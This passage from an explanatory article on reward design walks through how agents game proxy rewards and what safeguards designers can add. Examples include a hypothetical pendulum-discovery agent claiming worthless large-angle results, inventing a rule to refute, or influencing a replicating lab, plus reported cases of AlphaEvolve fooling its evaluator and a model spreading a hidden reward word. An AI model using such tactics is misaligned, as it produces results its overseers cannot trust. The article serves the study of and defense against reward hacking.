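| Sum, replication at half weight | 3.70 | 3.83 |
| Replication multiplies the other two | 3.20 | 0 |

The sound experiment earns the higher total only while the weight on replication is above about 0.64, the gap between the two scale bonuses. That threshold applies only to this pair of experiments, and no fixed weight is safe when the scale bonus can grow without limit. In a simulator that accepts any number, an agent could earn 13.8 for scale by testing a magnitude a million times larger than before.

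In the last row, replication acts as a validation condition:

reward = replication × (*w*₁ × scale + *w*₂ × distinction)

The unsound experiment now earns no reward, whatever the weights are. The check doesn't have to be very reliable. With weights of 1, the 170-degree release earns more than the sound experiment only if its pass rate is more than 83% of the sound experiment's. But if the agent can make ten unsound claims in the time one sound experiment takes, that threshold drops to about 8%.

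### What the condition costs

A validation condition also withholds the reward for true findings that no other laboratory can check yet. Suppose only the agent's laboratory can swing a pendulum in a vacuum. The agent's findings there earn nothing until somebody else builds a vacuum chamber, while one more confirmation of rule B in ordinary air could earn its reward within a day. The agent would learn to prefer questions that other laboratories are already equipped to answer.

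The designer could give the agent part of the reward in advance and take it back if the check fails. With a fifth given in advance, the agent would receive 0.77 for the 170-degree release and lose it later. But the agent would keep the advance for any claim that nobody checks, so it would gain by making claims that are hard to check. Withholding the whole reward until the check is done avoids this, but is usually too slow for training.

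### Four ways a measure fails

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and a validation condition stops only some of them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

Regressional failure comes from noise, which makes the highest scores partly luck. Suppose the agent measures the period once at each of 50 angles and reports the angle where the measured period most exceeds a correct rule's prediction. The reported excess will average about 0.022 s, although the true excess is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable with any inexact measure.

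The damage from the noise depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimizing a measure too hard is useless for the goal or harmful to it. When errors follow a bell curve, the top-scoring proposal out of 1,000 is still much better than average. Suppose instead that a bug in the scoring program adds between 0 and 100 points to one proposal in 100, while real merit varies by only a point or so. The top-scoring proposal is then usually the one with the largest error, and its merit is close to average.

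Extremal failure happens when a high score lies in a region where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds, as with the 170-degree release. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Extremal failure can also happen because a formula, such as rule A, was always too simple. Rule A's error is invisible below 10 degrees.

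In causal failure, someone acts on the measure or one of its causes in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. When two laboratories that work separately agree, it is usually because both are right, so their agreement counts as evidence. But if the agent sends its own calibration file to the second laboratory, the two will agree even if the file is wrong.

Adversarial failure involves another party with a different goal. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An agent does the same kind of thing when it makes up an absurd rule C and is rewarded for refuting it.

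Requiring replication stops the 170-degree release and removes much of the noise. It doesn't stop the agent from refuting rule C, because the refutation is true and every competent laboratory will confirm it. The requirement also fails if the agent can influence the second laboratory. A validation condition checks only whether a claim is correct, so the designer still has to decide whether the claim was worth testing.

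### Can any proxy be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward is impossible to game. They compare policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

*J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π′) and *J*_proxy(π) > *J*_proxy(π′)

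*J* is the total reward a policy can expect. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean three rooms of equal true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is truly worth more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

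That robot follows fixed plans. Once policies can involve chance, almost every proxy fails, even one that ranks all the individual experiments correctly. Take three pendulum experiments with these values:

| | 90 degrees | 20 degrees | 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that chooses between 90 and 5 degrees by tossing a coin has an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.5. If it switches to always choosing 20 degrees, its proxy reward rises to 0.6 and its true reward falls to 0.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the available policies include a region in which all the probabilities can vary slightly, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal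 policies doesn't help, because that set also contains such a region.

The definition is very strict, as the researchers acknowledge. In the table, an agent that maximizes the proxy still chooses 90 degrees, the best choice under the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more practical definition from 2024, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy in the table is safe by that standard. The weighted sum with replication at half weight could still fail, because an agent that maximizes it would choose the worthless release at 170 degrees.

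Skalse and colleagues find that a finite list of policies always has a safe proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem by adding the condition that the policies must differ in more than one direction. If the agent can only decide how often to run experiment X instead of Y, any reward either rises with that frequency, falls with it or ignores it, so no safe alternative exists.

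The 2026 paper also extends the analysis to agents that plan in a simulator. On large sets of policies, an imperfect simulator almost inevitably ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the reward is perfect. The guarantee for finite lists does not carry over to simulators, but the paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before the simulator's errors could reverse a ranking by more than a chosen amount.

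Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization. A designer could give the pendulum agent a fixed list of approved experiments and check how the proxy ranks each pair. This would make gaming harder, but it would also prevent the agent from running experiments that nobody put on the list, which a discovery agent is supposed to think of.

### How much optimization is too much?

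Measurements of this began with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues. Testing against people would have taken too many judgments, so a "gold-standard" reward model supplied the labels instead. The team trained proxy models on these labels and then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold-standard score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the score follows the curve

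*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, which measures how far training has shifted the model's answers. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. In this formula, the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, so they have the same problem.

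The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the improvement in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

where σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, *K* is the divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the ceiling and may do harm.

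If every answer is relevant (*p* = 1), 1,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.6 nats and an improvement of at most 3.9σ. A million comparisons support 14.5 nats and 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises the maximum improvement by less than 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted form explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

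These findings apply most directly to agents that train on the verdicts of a learned judge, such as a model that scores research ideas, and less to agents whose reward is calculated from a measured time. The theory assumes that true merit follows a bell curve, and it limits how much the agent can gain but not how much it can lose by exploiting a bug in the judge. Still, a designer who uses a judge should decide how far to optimize based on the number of judgments used to train it, and stop there even if the score is still rising.

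### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

Designers add some bonuses only because the main reward is too rare to learn from, but an agent can learn to pursue such a bonus instead of the main reward. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned a bonus for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 m.

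Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. In their solution, the designer gives every situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*), like a height on a map, and the bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. A simplified bicycle problem in lecture slides by Klassen (2016) shows the effect without discounting. Every move costs 1 and reaching the goal pays 100. If each step forward also brings a bonus of 3, it earns 2 overall while a step back costs 1, so the agent can rock back and forth and gain 1 each time. If the potential rises by 3 at each step towards the goal, a step back costs 4 and each round trip loses 2.

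The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the ranking of the actions stays the same and so does the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from one that rescales the reward.

The scale bonus ln(*x*/*x*_max) almost qualifies, with ln *x*_max as its potential. But the guarantee requires the potential to finish at the same value no matter what the agent does, and the pendulum agent keeps its 2.83 after the release at 170 degrees. If the designer subtracted the accumulated scale bonus at the end of each run, the sound experiment in the weighted sum would earn 2 and the other would earn 1, with all weights at 1. The bonus could still help the agent learn to try larger angles during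 a long run.

Information gain without discounting is also a difference in potential, with Φ equal to minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so the potential depends on what the agent knows and not on its physical surroundings. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theorem to this case by letting the potential depend on everything the agent has observed. Such a bonus leaves the best way of learning unchanged. If the potential is also bounded and never falls, the agent can't settle on a final policy that collects bonuses at the expense of the real reward. The paper converts a curiosity bonus to this form to counter the noisy-television problem, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers methods for converting any bonus.

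For the same reason, shaping can't correct a badly chosen main reward. If the main reward is accuracy and the agent's best policy is to keep timing 5-degree swings, adding a correctly shaped information bonus won't change which policy is best. Shaping is more useful alongside a validation condition, where the main reward is sound but rare and the agent needs feedback along the way.

### Setting the weights in practice

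AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise a score. Google Cloud's user guidance, *Reward hacking prevention*, describes three ways AlphaEvolve can game that score. When the score is a weighted sum, AlphaEvolve may raise one part and ignore the others. When the score subtracts a penalty for breaking a constraint, it may break the constraint if the gain in score exceeds the penalty. It may also find inputs that make the evaluation program return a falsely high score.

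Google Cloud recommends lowering the weight of any part of the score that is overused, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. If a constraint is ignored, it recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, adding an instruction that solutions that break the constraint are invalid regardless of their score. A larger penalty works only until some solution gains more by breaking the constraint than the penalty subtracts. A program that gives every violation a score of zero would enforce the constraint more reliably than either remedy.

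The page's advice on protecting the evaluator is more concrete. It recommends putting the scoring code in a file the language model can't see, confirming that nothing outside the permitted section has changed, and running each program twice to check that it gives the same output. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer. The page also recommends testing the winning programs on held-out data afterwards, but it gives no figures on how often the problems occur or how well the remedies work.

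In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied a drawback of adjusting weights through trial runs. They surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, but the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. To set the reward, the experts had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

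Even so, 53% of them wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended. Many thought of the reward as a grade for each step, whereas the learning algorithm adds up the rewards from all the steps. A small reward for not being thirsty can look harmless at each step but add up to more than the reward for eating, so the agent stays beside the water.

The study also found that 68% of the experts had fitted their reward too closely to one learning algorithm or its settings. In the study's computer experiments, the rewards that worked best under one set of conditions often did poorly under another, and the two rankings were largely uncorrelated. Weights tested on one pendulum agent may therefore suit only that agent. A replication weight of 0.65 would pass a trial on the 90- and 170-degree experiments but fail once a larger scale bonus became available.

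The published code of a small training environment that simulates a particle-physics experiment shows how hard such effects are to foresee. A claimed discovery can earn up to 5 points, but the code deducts 4 if the agent states a confidence of at least 0.8 and gets the particle's mass badly wrong or its decay wrong. An agent that states 0.79 instead of 1 loses only about 0.1 points if it is right and avoids the whole deduction if it is wrong. To maximize its expected reward, it should therefore claim full confidence only when it is more than about 97% sure, and otherwise stay just below the threshold.

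The same score includes up to 0.25 for unspent resources and up to 0.5 for confidence that matches accuracy. An agent that runs no experiments and submits a worthless claim with zero confidence would earn both in full, for 0.75 points, before any deduction for skipping steps. Awarding these bonuses only for a correct claim would prevent this, but it would also remove the reward for admitting ignorance.

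### When gaming appears during training

A loophole in a reward does no harm until the agent finds it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company's report on its own experiments, looks at how quickly that happens. The researchers trained a language model with one billion parameters to write short texts that met visible requirements, such as using no commas. They secretly added a reward for an irrelevant word, "silver":

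reward = (1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × hidden score

Training makes a response more likely if it scores higher than other responses to the same prompt. Once a few responses happen to contain "silver", they score higher than the rest, and training makes the word more common.

| What the visible score required | Visible score during training | Steps until half the hidden reward was won |
|---|---|---|
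| Every check passed at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Gaming spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved, because only the hidden word then distinguished one response from another. In a separate test, a word that initially appeared in 0.16% of responses appeared in almost half by step 100. Trying to forbid gaming made it start sooner. With an instruction in the prompt not to write about metals, "silver" began to spread rapidly at step 41 instead of step 64. The effect was weaker in a model three times as large.

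Prime Intellect concludes that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on how the reward is specified. The evidence is modest because the company gives a single figure for each setting and tested only small models for 100 steps. The researchers also built the loophole into the reward, and in these tests the training dynamics mainly affected how long the model took to exploit it.

The result for "every check passed at once" is relevant to validation conditions because both are all-or-nothing. The model could earn the hidden-word reward while failing the task, because that reward was outside the condition. Similarly, if a designer makes the scale and distinction bonuses depend on replication but adds a separate bonus for clear writing, an agent that can't yet produce replicable results will learn to write clearly. Every term should therefore go inside the condition, and the agent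 should train on problems it can solve some of the time.

### Matching safeguards to failures

Designers have several other safeguards to choose from, and each prevents a different failure.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each bonus | One large term outweighing the rest | Many small gains |
| Bonus that shrinks with repetition | Endless income from one source | Old experiments relabeled as new |
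| Separate systems for proposing and scoring | Rivals written to lose, edits to the scoring code | Blind spots that both systems share |
| Hidden audits | Tuning to a known test | An occasional false claim |
| Human review of a sample | Correct but pointless results | Errors that reviewers can't see |

The easiest way to repair the weighted sum is to cap the scale bonus. With a cap of 2 and replication at half weight, the 90-degree swing scores 3.5 and the 170-degree release scores 3. Both experiments get the same bonuses for scale and distinction, so any positive weight on replication puts the 90-degree swing ahead.

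How fast a bonus shrinks determines how much an agent can earn through repetition. With a bonus of 1/√*N* for the *N*th repetition, 10,000 repetitions earn about 199 in total, whereas a bonus that starts at 1 and halves each time never totals more than 2. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that novelty bonuses that fade with familiarity can still change the best policy, because they aren't differences in potential.

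Hidden audits are better at catching repeated false claims than a single one. If an audit checks one claim in 20 at random, it has a 92% chance of checking at least one of an agent's 50 false claims, but only a 5% chance of checking the false claim of an agent that makes just one.

Human reviewers can reject experiments that no formula would flag as pointless, such as repeating a pendulum swing with a weight of a different color. But they can read only a few results. Suppose ten results out of 1,000 come from gaming. A random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including any of them. Gaming raises the score, though, so the ten may well be among the 50 highest. If they are, 20 results drawn at random from those 50 would almost certainly include at least one. Reviewers should still draw part of the sample from all the results, because an agent could learn to keep the scores of its gamed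 results just below the cutoff.
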